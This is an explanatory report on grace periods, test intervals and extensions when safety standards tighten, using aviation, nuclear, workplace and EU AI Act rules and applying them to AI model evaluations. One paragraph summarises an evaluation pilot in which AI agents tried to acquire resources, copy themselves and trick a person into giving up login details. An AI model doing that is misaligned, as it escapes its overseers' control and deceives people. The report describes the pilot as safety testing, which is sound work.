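# Grace periods and test intervals when safety testing standards become stricter

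## What happens when a safety test becomes stricter

Aircraft, reactors, medical devices and, more recently, AI models have to pass safety tests before people may use them, and often again at intervals afterwards. Sometimes engineers discover a new way for a part to fail, or a better way to measure a known danger, and the overseer (a regulator or a company's own safety office) adopts a stricter test. Systems already in use by then, called legacy systems, passed the old test. Some of them cannot pass the new one, and others cannot take it yet because nobody is ready to give it.

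The overseer can stop systems that don't fully meet a new requirement, exempt them, or let them run for a limited time while their owners bring them into compliance. Any such temporary permission is a transition allowance. The best-known form is the grace period, the time between the adoption of a requirement and the date when it becomes binding or the overseer starts enforcing it.

Adopting a stricter test does not change the system being tested. An aeroplane with a crack in its wing was no safer the day before the inspection order than the day after. The overseer now knows more or tolerates less risk, so the old result counts for less. Until the system passes the new test or leaves service, there is a gap in which people are using something that has not passed the test now considered adequate. The danger during this gap depends on how long it lasts and how fast the chance of failure grows.

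### Pass marks and the two ways to be wrong

OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide that the International Organization of Legal Metrology publishes jointly with other standards bodies, describes testing in general as three steps: measure a property, compare the result with the requirement, and decide what to do. The guide distinguishes two limits that people often conflate. The tolerance limit bounds the true values that the rule permits, for instance no more than 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury in a litre of waste water. The acceptance limit, or pass mark, bounds the measured values that count as a pass. Because measurements contain error, a cautious inspector might accept only water that reads 9 or below, and the range between 9 and 10 is then a "guard band".

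An overseer can make a test stricter by lowering the tolerance, moving the pass mark further inside it, measuring something new, or testing more often. AI developers have pass marks too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects several of them and was published by METR, a non-profit that designs tests of AI models. Under one, xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. If xAI lowered that figure to 1 in 100, an unchanged model that answers 1 in 30 would go from pass to fail.

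With any pass mark, a tester may mistakenly accept an item that does not conform or reject one that does. OIML calls the probability of the first error the consumer's risk and the probability of the second the producer's risk. For a legacy system, the same two errors are leaving an unsafe system in use and stopping a safe one. However, OIML's risks concern decisions based on a measurement, and a legacy system that has not taken the new test has no such measurement. The overseer must instead rely on the old pass, the service record and the behaviour of similar systems.

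Whether to stop a system until it takes the new test depends on how likely it is to be unsafe and how much would be lost by making the wrong choice. Let *p* be the probability that the system is unsafe, *L* the loss from leaving an unsafe system in use until the new test, and *S* the loss from stopping a safe one for that time. Stopping has the lower expected loss when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*S*, or *p* > *S* / (*S* + *L*). If *L* is 99 times *S*, the overseer should stop the system at any probability above 1%. Nobody knows these quantities that precisely for an AI model, and *S* includes more than money, since patients may go without a device that works. But the formula helps explain why two people who agree that a system is probably safe can still disagree about stopping it, because they put different values on *L*. OIML leaves the choice of limits to business or policy judgement, which seems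 right.

### Two clocks

People often confuse the deadline for first meeting a new test with the test interval. The test interval is the longest time (or the most use or change) allowed between two tests of the same system.

Aviation rules usually state both the grace period and the test interval in one sentence. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair every aircraft concerned. A draft revision of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual* gives model wording that requires an inspection within 25 hours of service after the effective date, "and thereafter at intervals not to exceed 25 hours". The first 25-hour period runs once, from the effective date, and each later one runs from the previous inspection. The two periods are the same length in this template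 but need not be. In a 2026 directive on Diamond aircraft, whose text FR Tracker reproduces, the first repeat inspection is due within 200 hours or 12 months of the initial one, and later repeats are due at intervals of up to 210 hours or 13 months.

The FAA uses "grace period" narrowly, to mean the extra time given to aeroplanes that have already passed a new inspection limit when the rule takes effect. Suppose an engineer finds fatigue cracks at 10,000 landings and decides that every aeroplane needs an inspection before it reaches 5,000. The rule would immediately ground aeroplanes that have already passed 5,000, so the engineer gives them extra time. A typical formula in the FAA's draft sets the deadline at 5,000 total flight hours or 300 flight hours after the effective date, whichever comes later, so an aeroplane with 6,000 hours on that date may fly another 300. To set the grace period,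 the engineer weighs the urgency of the danger against the time the work takes, the supply of spare parts and the airlines' maintenance schedules, and sometimes still decides to ground the aircraft.

Recurring tests have their own form of leeway, the interval extension, which lets an operator perform a test later than its interval allows, up to a stated limit. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document *Certificate of Compliance No. 1014 Appendix A* requires an operator to check a pressure within 12 hours of the previous check, but allows the interval to stretch to 1.25 times its length, or 15 hours. The NRC's standard wording for this rule does not extend the deadline for tests required only "once".

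*H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant, Unit No. 2* (NRC, 2018) includes a licence condition that sets deadlines for the first tests after a regulator changes the testing requirements for a running plant. If a test is entirely new, the operator must perform it within one full interval after the change takes effect. If the test already existed and only its pass mark has changed, the interval starts from the last time the operator performed it. Suppose a test has a 24-month interval and was last done 20 months before the change. It is due four months after the change if only the pass mark is new, which is 20 months sooner than if the whole test were new. The plant keeps running in the meantime in both cases, so an operator who did a 24-month test just before its pass mark changed could run for nearly two years before anyone checks the equipment against the new mark.

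### An invented example: the model in month three

The same questions arise for evaluations of frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability available. In an evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks under controlled conditions to learn what it can do and how it tends to behave. Convergence Analysis (2024) described an early pilot in which METR gave 12 tasks to four AI agents built on GPT-4 and Claude to see whether they could acquire resources and copy themselves. All four found a password stored in a file system, but none managed to trick a student into giving up login details. METR concluded that the agents were far from being able to acquire resources and copy themselves, but that better tools or further training could change the result.

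That caveat is the main reason these tests change so often. Models improve, and so do the methods for drawing out what a given model can do, known as elicitation. In the policy that METR quotes, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may later do in real use. A deployed model's test result goes out of date even if its internal parameters don't change, because people find better prompts and connect the model to better tools. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in METR's 2025 survey, six months of progress in elicitation was enough to call for a new comprehensive assessment. Anthropic counted in calendar months because it had no better way to measure that progress.

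In a hypothetical case, a company evaluates its deployed AI model every six months. The model passed its last evaluation at month zero, so the next is due at month six. In month three, the overseer adopts a new test that the model cannot yet pass.

The gap opens in month three unless the overseer stops the model at once. If the overseer followed the Robinson licence and treated the change as a new pass mark on an existing test, the model would have to pass by month six, leaving a gap of up to three months. If it treated the test as entirely new, the deadline would be month nine and the gap could last up to six months. Or the overseer could reason like an FAA engineer, judge the danger urgent, and set the deadline at month four, leaving a gap of up to one month. If the model doesn't pass by the deadline and stays in use, the gap continues after the grace period ends.

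### Why the test goes unmet, and what to do about it

The overseer can respond in four ways. It can stop use of the system. It can exempt the system from the new test, permanently or for a time, which lawyers call grandfathering. It can defer the requirement without changing its content. Or it can permit continued use with conditions, such as compensating measures (extra restrictions, inspections or safeguards that apply until the system passes). Which response makes sense depends on why the model in the example "cannot yet pass", a phrase that covers three quite different situations.

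If a model fails the new test, the overseer has direct evidence of a problem. Time alone will not fix it, so a grace period with no repair under way only prolongs the exposure. One FAA template requires an operator who finds a crack to repair it before the next flight, and a milder one allows 50 hours of service. Both set a deadline for the repair as well as for the inspection. The equivalent for the model is to stop it, or to permit it with restrictions that reduce this particular danger while the developer works on a fix due by a set date.

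If the test, or the technical standard behind it, is not ready, the overseer has no new evidence about any particular system and the owner can do little to comply, so the natural response is to defer the requirement. The EU faced this problem with the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use in recruitment and credit scoring. In November 2025, as IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported, the European Commission proposed that the duties should apply only after it had confirmed that enough support for compliance, such as harmonised standards, was available. Such a deferral needs a backstop date, on which the requirement applies whether or not the preparations are finished. Otherwise, slow standard-writers could postpone a law indefinitely. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's analysis, noted that the amendments did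 not change the legal thresholds and included fixed final dates in case standards came late.

Pausing development can also be a defensible response to a missing test. Magic, which builds AI models for coding, pledged in the policy that METR reproduces to halt further development if its models passed certain benchmark scores before it had adequate evaluations for dangerous capabilities. A pause is more reasonable for Magic than it would have been for the EU because it does not take a working product away from anyone. Magic also writes its own evaluations, so it can end the pause itself, whereas a recruiter in Lyon cannot speed up a European standards committee.

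In the remaining case, the test exists and the model might well pass it, but there are too few assessors or too little time. Both safe and unsafe systems are then left waiting. Stopping them all would mostly penalise developers for delays they can't control, but a blanket exemption would permanently let unsafe systems through. Conditional permission fits best, ideally with the most dangerous systems tested first. American workplace law has a procedure for this. OSHA's *Variance Program* explains that an employer may ask the Occupational Safety and Health Administration for a temporary variance when it cannot meet a new standard in time because building work is unfinished, or because technical staff, materials or equipment are temporarily unavailable. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (1999), the employer must show that it cannot comply by the date, that it is taking all available steps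 to protect its workers, and that it has an effective programme for complying as quickly as practicable. According to the text on FindLaw, the application must also state when the employer expects to comply.

AI has had the same shortage. Convergence Analysis judged in 2024 that government agencies lacked the staff and expertise to develop thorough evaluations, and that METR was arguably the only reputable outside body auditing frontier models for dangers other than misalignment. The field moves fast, so that assessment may be out of date, but the same bottleneck is plausible whenever many developers face a new test at once.

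Exemption fits none of the three situations especially well. It is most defensible for a system that is expensive to change and will soon leave service. Exempting a model that its developer will retire in two months is easier to justify than exempting a reactor with decades left on its licence, provided the developer does retire the model on time.

Real cases often involve several of these reasons at once. Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained 2026* (2026), an unsigned page and therefore weak evidence, attributes the European delay to late standards, late guidance and too few assessment bodies. Owners of systems that would fail also have an incentive to report that the standard is unclear or that no assessor was free, because those explanations get them more time. An overseer who accepts them without checking will give the longest gaps to some of the least safe systems.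 This is a good argument for the American practice of making the applicant prove the reason, and for asking the developer in month three to run whatever part of the new test already exists.

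## How risk grows between tests

Engineers who maintain emergency equipment have a simple formula for how the chance of failure rises between tests. An emergency pump is usually idle, so if it breaks, nobody notices until someone tests it or needs it in an accident.

### A hidden fault and a regular test

Suppose that faults appear at a constant rate λ, and that operators find them only through a test every T hours. At t hours after a test, the probability that the pump has a fault is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The probability therefore climbs in an almost straight line, from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, and its average is half its final value:

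average unavailability ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

Unavailability here means the fraction of time the pump would not work if someone needed it. Golay (2005) derived the result this way for students at MIT in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*.

A pump that develops one fault per 100,000 hours and is tested every 730 hours, or roughly once a month, has an average unavailability of 0.00001 × 730 / 2 = 0.00365, so it would fail in about 1 emergency in 274. If the operators stretch every interval by 25%, the leeway that nuclear rules commonly give, the interval becomes 912.5 hours and the average unavailability rises to 0.00456, or 1 emergency in 219. Just before a test, the pump is twice as likely to fail as it is on average, with a failure probability of 0.0073 on the normal schedule and 0.0091 on the stretched one.

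A single late test adds much less risk than repeated delays. If one test is 182.5 hours late and the next is done on its original date, the expected time with a hidden fault over the two months rises from 5.3 to 5.7 hours.

Nuclear engineers use this linear rule to justify longer intervals. Nguyen and Kitzmiller (2016), in *Technical Specification Surveillance Requirement Frequency Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants*, examined the breakers that cut power to a reactor's control rods so that the rods drop and shut it down. To model testing every six months instead of every two, they tripled the breakers' failure probability. The estimated frequency of core damage rose by 0.4 in a million per year, within the guideline of 1 in a million. To check their assumptions, they tripled the failure probability again, and the increase came to 1.8 in a million, over the guideline. They still judged the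 longer interval acceptable because the main estimate was within the guideline and other considerations supported it. The industry's procedure permits this, but the result depends on knowing λ to within a factor of three.

The rule also needs adjusting for backup equipment. If a plant has two identical pumps and needs only one, the system fails only when both are faulty. The probability of that is about (λt)², and its average over an interval is (λT)²/3, so stretching T by 25% raises the average by 56%. Golay showed that staggering the tests, with one pump halfway through its interval when the other is due, cuts the average from 1/3 to 5/24 of (λT)². However, these formulas ignore faults with a single cause that disable both pumps. Such faults matter a lot in practice, and they would matter even more for AI, since every copy of a model has the same parameters and therefore the same flaws.

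### What the formula leaves out

The λT/2 result assumes a perfect test, immediate repair and a constant failure rate. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen say a perfect test must match the conditions of a real emergency, reveal every dangerous fault and introduce no new ones, and the repair must leave the equipment as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic but sometimes realistic enough. Slow repair is the easiest to correct for, because it adds roughly λ times the repair time to the unavailability, or 0.0006 for a 60-hour repair of the pump. A constant failure rate means that an old pump is no more likely to break in the next hour than a new one, which is wrong for parts that wear out.

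The formula also assumes that only tests reveal faults, but some are found in other ways. Sirén and Jänkälä (2016), in *Risk-Informed Optimization of Surveillance Test Intervals*, reviewed the failure records of the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, which belongs to their employer, Fortum. They found that 32% of the failures had come to light without a scheduled test, for example through an alarm, a walk-round, ordinary operation or luck. If r is that share, multiplying the test interval by k multiplies unavailability by r + (1 − r)k. Tripling the interval would multiply unavailability by 2.36 for the plant's equipment as a whole, and by 2.76 for standby pumps, where r was only 0.12.

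Testing can also cause harm. Operators may have to take equipment out of service for a test, and they can wear it out or put it back incorrectly. In Golay's example, faults appear once per 10,000 hours, each test takes 25 hours, and occasional repairs add 0.6 hours on average. The best interval is √(2 × 25.6 / 0.0001), or about 716 hours, and testing more often makes the equipment less available. Sirén and Jänkälä found the same effect in a group of three safety systems tested every four weeks, where halving the interval would have raised the estimated risk. They recommended longer intervals for 27 of the 57 tests they studied. Nineteen of those changes, from 4 weeks to 12, together raised the estimated frequency of core damage by only 0.73%.

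A longer interval between tests is sometimes harmless and occasionally safer. This applies poorly to AI models, because a developer can evaluate a copy while the original stays in service. Frequent evaluation takes money and skilled people, but it doesn't wear out the model.

### Faults that the test misses

When a standard changes, the most important assumption is that the test reveals every fault. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, shows the effect of a test that misses some faults, using an invented shut-off valve that fails dangerously 0.016 times per year. If the plant fully tests the valve only at a shutdown every four years, the valve's average unavailability is 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032.

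The operators then add a partial test every three months, moving the valve only some of the way so that the plant can keep running. This reveals a stuck valve or a failed solenoid, which together account for 0.009 failures per year. It does not reveal a valve that fails to close completely, or certain unknown failures, which account for the other 0.007. The new average is

0.009 × 0.25 / 2 + 0.007 × 4 / 2 ≈ 0.001 + 0.014 = 0.015

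The partial test more than halves the unavailability. If the operators ran it every hour, the first term would fall almost to zero, but the second would stay at 0.014. In Rausand and Lundteigen's general formula, if a test reveals a fraction C of faults and only a complete overhaul every T′ hours reveals the rest, the average unavailability is approximately CλT/2 + (1 − C)λT′/2. Without an overhaul, the missed faults may stay hidden for the whole life of the system, or until an emergency exposes them.

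Nobody knows C exactly. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* notes that reliability calculations typically include an assumption about coverage. Muhlheim, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Technical Specification Surveillance Interval Extension Using Self-Diagnostics*, argue that coverage can never be 100%, because engineers do not know all the ways a system can fail. They studied digital reactor-protection equipment that checks itself continuously between manual tests. If those self-checks reveal 90% of faults and staff repair them promptly, only a tenth wait for the manual test, which would cut the pump's 0.00365 to about 0.0004. Continuous monitoring of a deployed AI model could help in the same way, but only with the kinds of misuse it detects.

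An overseer often adopts a new test because someone has discovered faults that the old one misses. Suppose the monthly pump test misses a fifth of all faults, the pump is five years old, and a new test would reveal the missed ones. Those faults appear at a rate of 2 per million hours, and no one has found or repaired any in 43,800 hours, so the probability that the pump now has one is about 8%. The monthly test has meanwhile kept the average probability of the other faults at about 0.3%. Running the old test 25% late would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to that average. Postponing the new test by a month would leave the 8% in place for another month, and running the old test every day would not reduce it.

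When a repeat of an old test is late, the only undiscovered faults are those that have appeared since the last pass, whereas the first round of a new test may have to clear up faults from the system's whole past. This is a good reason to hold the first round sooner than the regular interval would suggest. Unless the regulator has separate evidence that such faults are rare, it also counts against the licence for the Robinson reactor, which gives the operator one full interval to perform an entirely new test.

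Some flaws are in the system from the start and do not build up over time. Golay uses a constant term for defects that a test does not examine, and in his example a value of 0.02 raises the average unavailability from about 0.070 to 0.087. A dangerous capability that an evaluation missed is probably closer to this case than to the pump. If the model in the invented example can help with a kind of attack that the old evaluation did not cover, it could probably already do so at month zero. Bringing the month-six evaluation forward would not help unless the evaluators also changed its content.

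### Damage that grows

Engineers calculate inspection intervals for aircraft cracks differently. A new crack is too small to find. It later becomes detectable, and then reaches its critical size, at which the structure can no longer carry the loads it must withstand. An inspection is useful only between those two points. Under an approach called damage tolerance, engineers assume that cracks exist, estimate how long one takes to grow from detectable to critical, and schedule inspections often enough that more than one falls within that time.

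American military practice is to set the inspection interval at no more than half the time a missed crack would take to reach its critical size. In an example on the website of AFGROW, a program for calculating crack growth, inspections are planned every 10,000 flight hours, so a crack that remains after an inspection must not become critical within 20,000. If inspections were 20,000 hours apart, a crack missed at one could become critical by the next. Inspecting every 10,000 hours gives inspectors a second chance to find it. If each inspection has a 90% chance of finding a detectable crack, and misses are independent, two inspections will both miss it only 1% of the time. Misses may not be independent, though, since a crack in an awkward corner is hard to find on every visit. The margin also allows for cracks in service growing in ways that analysis and laboratory tests did not capture,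 according to AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth*.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) follows similar reasoning in its civil rule, *CS 25.571 Damage tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure* (2017). The damage that engineers assume in their strength calculations must be consistent with how detectable it is at first and how it grows afterwards. EASA may also certify a new type before engineers have completed the full-scale fatigue test, in which they load an airframe repeatedly on the ground to imitate years of flying. Until they finish and EASA approves the resulting life limit, no aeroplane of that type may exceed half the flights or hours already accumulated on the test airframe. If the test airframe has been through 40,000 simulated flights, each aeroplane in service is limited to 20,000. This seems an unusually sensible way to let people use a system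 before its test is complete, because the limit rises only as the test airframe accumulates more flights or hours.

Engineers disagree about how complex these calculations should be. They often simplify by following one large crack, but smaller cracks nearby can interact with it, so inspections scheduled around the large crack alone may find damage too late. An FAA advisory report (2023) describes a working group's vote on whether official guidance should include acceptable ways of dealing with this problem. The group's four airlines voted in favour. The other voting members, including all the aircraft manufacturers, voted against, partly because they feared that regulators would treat examples as requirements. Existing FAA guidance lets engineers choose between a simple analysis with conservative assumptions and a more detailed one to justify a longer interval.

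Under the crack method, a better test can safely allow more time between inspections, because an instrument that finds smaller cracks makes the useful period start earlier. If engineers instead learn that cracks grow twice as fast as they thought, the 20,000 hours become 10,000 and the interval must fall to 5,000. An aeroplane last inspected 6,000 hours ago is then immediately overdue.

To schedule AI evaluations in the same way, a developer would need a test that gives a warning well before a model becomes dangerous, and an estimate of the time between the warning and the danger. The estimate is much harder to get. An aircraft engineer can load a piece of metal in a laboratory until it breaks, measuring the crack as it grows, while an AI developer has to extrapolate from a few earlier models.

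### When the hazard itself doubles

A fault in an idle pump does no harm until an emergency occurs. HSE's rule of thumb is that the test interval multiplied by the rate of emergencies should be far below 1, so that testers usually find the fault before an emergency occurs. A popular AI model is in use all the time, so it cannot meet that condition. A more suitable quantity is the hazard, h(t), the rate at which serious harm occurs while the system is in use. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the accumulated hazard, which is close to the probability of at least one harmful event when that probability is small.

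If the hazard is constant, twice the time means twice the accumulated hazard. Suppose instead that it starts at h₀ and doubles every D months, so that h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/D). The accumulated hazard over T months is then

H(T) = ∫₀ᵀ h₀ · 2^(t/D) dt = h₀ · (D / ln 2) · (2^(T/D) − 1)

With D = 4 months, the accumulated hazard H is 3.9h₀ after three months and 10.6h₀ after six, about 2.7 times as much. The second three months contribute 63% of the six-month total, so cutting time from the end of a long grace period reduces the hazard more than proportionally.

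The table applies this to the invented example, in which the stricter test arrived in month three. It shows the accumulated hazard for each possible deadline, assuming the model stays in use and passes on the last permitted day. The unit is one month of use at the hazard level of month three.

| Deadline | Gap | Constant hazard | Doubling every 6.5 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
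|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month four | 1 month | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Month six | 3 months | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Month nine | 6 months | 6.0 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 13.0 |

The hazard's growth rate hardly matters over a one-month gap between tests. Over a six-month gap, if the hazard doubled every three months, an overseer who assumed it stayed constant would underestimate the accumulated hazard by more than half.

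The doubling times in the table come from measurements of what AI models can do, because nobody has measured how fast their hazard grows. METR estimates a model's task horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the 89 days may be a little short. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. METR also said in May that its current set of tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, where the best recent models fall.

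Task horizon does not measure hazard, even when it is measured perfectly. A model may double its horizon in programming without getting any better at helping someone make a pathogen, and its developer may strengthen the safeguards in the meantime. Hazard could also jump when a model gains the last skill it needs for some attack. The trends compare successive models, whereas the model in the example stays the same and gains only from better elicitation. Four months is therefore probably too fast for an unchanged model. It is a more reasonable guess for a developer that keeps releasing new versions between evaluations.

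If hazard grows like this, a fixed test interval becomes less adequate each time it repeats. In the pump example, a test followed by a repair brings the probability of a fault back to zero. An AI evaluation reduces the hazard only if someone acts on the result, for instance by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. Suppose a developer evaluates every three months and changes nothing as a result, while the hazard doubles every four months. After a year the hazard is eight times as high, and the developer would have to evaluate about every two weeks to keep the accumulated hazard between tests at its original level. Few developers could keep running full evaluations that often. They would have to reduce the hazard, or run a simpler check often and start the full evaluation when the check shows a change.

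## Limited extensions of a test date

A test can fall due at a bad time, such as when the pump that needs testing is the only one working because mechanics have taken its twin apart. A regulator that allows no delay forces the operator to either test at that time or break the rules, but allowing unlimited delay would make the test interval meaningless. The NRC has rewritten its rules on late tests at American reactors several times since 1987 and published its reasons.

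### The 25% margin

Every American power reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work and how often the operator must test it. The NRC calls such a test a surveillance. SR 3.0.2, the rule from the first section, lets an operator extend a test interval to 1.25 times its length. A test due every 31 days may therefore be 7.75 days late, and a test due every 24 months may be six months late.

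The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005) gives the official explanation of the rule. The margin makes tests easier to schedule and lets the operator wait when conditions are unsuitable for testing, for instance because the plant's power level is changing or staff are already working on related equipment. The NRC adds that the margin does not significantly reduce reliability, because equipment will most likely pass any particular test. By this reasoning, the extra unavailability in the pump example is small enough to tolerate because the pump was rarely unavailable to begin with.

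Some tests are possible only while the reactor is shut down for refuelling, and for these the margin also allows for variation in how long a load of fuel lasts. With an 18-month interval, the operator has up to 22.5 months. When plants began to run for 24 months between refuellings, the NRC's *Changes in Technical Specification Surveillance Intervals to Accommodate a 24-Month Fuel Cycle* (1991) set out how they could lengthen the interval to match. The 25% margin still applied, so the limit rose from 22.5 months to 30. A percentage margin grows with the interval, and people who approve a longer interval can easily forget to count the larger margin.

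The exception for tests required "once" also covers the first of a series of checks that the operator must start after equipment fails. For example, if one of two emergency generators fails, the operator may have to check the other within an hour and every eight hours after that. The later checks can each be up to two hours late, but the first cannot be late. The NRC says one reason is that the first check usually confirms that the plant has not lost a safety function altogether. The licence also cannot extend an interval set by federal regulations, such as the interval between leak tests of the containment building.

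The reasoning behind the "once" exception applies quite well to a stricter test that an overseer has just adopted. A margin on a repeat test relies on the previous pass, which a legacy system doesn't have for a new test. The overseer may still have good reasons to grant a grace period, but they must be reasons that don't depend on a previous pass.

### How late tests add up

Each interval runs from the day the operator last performed the test, not the day it was due, so delays carry forward. If an operator performs a yearly test on 1 January 2020 and then uses the whole margin every time, the next four tests take place on 1 April 2021, 1 July 2022, 1 October 2023 and 1 January 2025. Over those five years, the operator does four tests instead of five without ever being late under the rule. Similarly, over 30 months, a developer who had to evaluate a model every six months, with a 25% margin,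 could do four evaluations instead of five.

The old version of the NRC's rule prevented this by limiting any three consecutive intervals to a combined 3.25 times the normal interval. An operator could use one full extension, or several smaller ones adding up to the same amount, within those three intervals. The third test in the example would have been due by 1 April 2023. Under the λT/2 formula, using one full extension in every three intervals would raise average unavailability by about 10%, compared with 25% for using the full extension every time.

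The NRC's *Line-Item Improvements in Technical Specifications* (1989) invited operators to remove the cap. The cap was meant to stop them from using the margin routinely, but it had not worked as a limit on refuelling tests. When refuelling dates moved, operators asked for exceptions, and NRC staff routinely granted them because the alternative was to shut down a reactor just to test it. For tests done while the plant is running, the NRC argued that postponing a test until conditions are suitable can improve safety, and that this outweighed any benefit from the cap. The cap also created extra work for operators, who had to track how much of the margin they had used.

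The argument about refuelling is strong. The argument about other tests seems weaker to me. A single late test can be safer than a badly timed one, but the cap already allowed for that, and the argument gives no reason why an operator would need to be late every time. Commonwealth Edison, whose request started the change, had at first asked to remove the cap only for 18-month refuelling tests at its LaSalle plant, and broadened the request after discussions with NRC staff. The narrower version would have solved most of the problem and kept a limit on accumulated delay for all other tests.

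The remaining restriction is a sentence in the "bases", the explanatory text that accompanies the specifications, saying that operators should not use the margin repeatedly just because it is convenient. The bases don't have the force of the rule. When operators objected in 2001 to the word "shall" in the bases of a neighbouring rule, the NRC (2001) changed it to "should", explaining that the rule imposes requirements and its bases clarify them. Under the cap, an inspector who suspected routine use only had to add up three numbers, but now the inspector has to argue about the operator's motives.

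### Tests that somebody missed

Operators also overlook tests. A clerk may enter the wrong date, or an engineer may discover that a procedure has never covered one of the contacts in a relay. The equipment probably works, but nobody has current evidence that it does. In the 1980s, the specifications could require the operator to treat such equipment as broken, which for some equipment meant shutting down the reactor before anyone had time to do the test.

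The NRC's *Sections 3.0 and 4.0 of the Standard Technical Specifications* (1987) called these shutdowns unnecessary. The NRC argued that it was overly conservative to assume equipment had failed just because a test was missed, since the vast majority of tests show that the equipment works. It therefore recommended giving the operator up to 24 hours to perform the missed test before treating the equipment as inoperable. The standard wording that followed, SR 3.0.3, allowed a delay of up to 24 hours or one test interval, whichever was less.

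In 1999 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the trade association of the American nuclear industry, proposed replacing "less" with "greater". The proposal is known as TSTF-358, and the NRC made it available to all plants in September 2001. For most equipment this one word made an enormous difference:

| Test interval | Latest time with the 25% margin | Delay after discovery, old rule | Delay after discovery, new rule |
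|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 15 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 31 days | 38.75 days | 24 hours | 31 days |
| 24 months | 30 months | 24 hours | 24 months |

Under both versions, the delay starts when somebody discovers the missed test. If an operator last did a 31-day test on 1 March, the next one is due by 8 April, including the margin. If nobody notices that it was missed until 1 June, the old rule requires the test by 2 June and the new one by 2 July. For the pump in the previous section, the probability of a hidden fault is about 2.2% on 2 June and 3.0% on 2 July, compared with a normal peak of 0.7%. Most of the increase above the normal peak comes from the weeks before anyone noticed the missed test.

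Under the new rule, the operator must evaluate and manage the risk of any delay longer than 24 hours, according to the NRC's *Surveillance Requirement (SR) Applicability* for the Crystal River plant in Florida. The accompanying bases add that the operator should do the test at the first reasonable opportunity, analyse important components quantitatively, and enter every missed test in the plant's programme for correcting problems. If the equipment fails the test, or the delay runs out, the operator must immediately treat it as inoperable. The delay doesn't apply to equipment that the operator already knows is broken.

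### The case for a longer delay

NEI's *Forwarding of TSTFs* (2000) gives the industry's argument that staff cannot prepare some tests in 24 hours and that other tests require a change in the state of the reactor. An operator who found that such a test had been missed could shut down, improvise a way to do the test at power, or ask the NRC for a temporary promise not to enforce the rule. Since 1996 the NRC had processed more than ten such requests, sometimes followed by an urgent change to the licence.

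Taking a reactor from full power to shutdown carries its own risks, on top of the harm that testing can do. In its draft safety evaluation of the rule change, the NRC (2001) accepted this argument and expected that, for most missed tests, a required risk evaluation would lead to a safer decision than a fixed 24-hour deadline. These shutdown risks are part of *S*, the loss from stopping a safe system in the first section's formula. Withdrawing an AI model for a month may harm people who rely on it, but switching it off carries no comparable danger, so this argument for delay is weaker for AI.

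NEI also searched 11,393 reports that operators had sent to the NRC between 1995 and 1998 and found 170 about missed tests. In 12 of those cases, the equipment failed when it was finally tested. All 12 involved tests that nobody had ever performed on that equipment. NEI found no case in which an operator had missed a regular test and the equipment then failed it.

These numbers are small and come from an interested party. Even if all of the other 158 reports concerned a single regular test, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%. Operators may also write up a missed test differently when the equipment turns out to be broken. Still, the result is roughly as expected, since equipment that has passed dozens of monthly tests will usually pass the next one.

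The 12 failures are more relevant to this report, because a stricter standard also leads to first tests of equipment that has been in use for years. NEI attributed the failures to design failures, oversights in procedures and long-term oversights in maintenance, and treated them as irrelevant to the proposal because they did not concern regular tests. The reports are evidence for the previous section's argument that a late first test is more dangerous than a late repeat. They don't give the failure rate of first tests, because NEI did not report how many of the 170 were first tests that the equipment passed.

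Operators later wanted to use the delay for first tests as well. The NRC's *Case Study 8* (2009), a paper from a meeting between the NRC and the industry, takes the position that they may if they reasonably expect the equipment to work and to pass. Its example is an untested contact on a relay where staff have tested the adjacent contacts. The paper calls "reasonable expectation" a high standard and would end the delay as soon as the operator no longer had that expectation. Allowing the delay is sensible for the relay but harder to defend as a general policy, because first tests accounted for every failure NEI found and the people who form the expectation are the ones who overlooked the test.

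### Objections to the longer delay

Public opposition to TSTF-358 was mild. The NRC received six sets of comments: three from operators, one from NEI, one from a law firm that represents operators and one from a member of the public. Most were about drafting. One operator thought the new risk evaluation was redundant, because a federal maintenance rule already required plants to assess risk before any maintenance. The NRC replied that the new evaluation instead determines how long the plant can safely run on an old test result.

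A member of the public pointed out that a licence cannot override a regulation, and the NRC agreed. An operator who misses a test has therefore broken the regulation if a regulation sets the interval, whatever the licence allows afterwards. But if only the licence sets the interval, an operator who follows SR 3.0.3 after missing the test has not violated anything. This leniency probably makes operators more willing to look for missed tests and report them, but it also removes most of the penalty for missing them.

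The NRC considered a significant rise in average risk highly unlikely, but said it could happen if operators missed many more tests, let several missed tests or repairs coincide in a dangerous combination, or managed risk badly in general. A single oversight that affects two similar components also raises the chance that both have failed from the same cause, so the operator has to include that in the evaluation.

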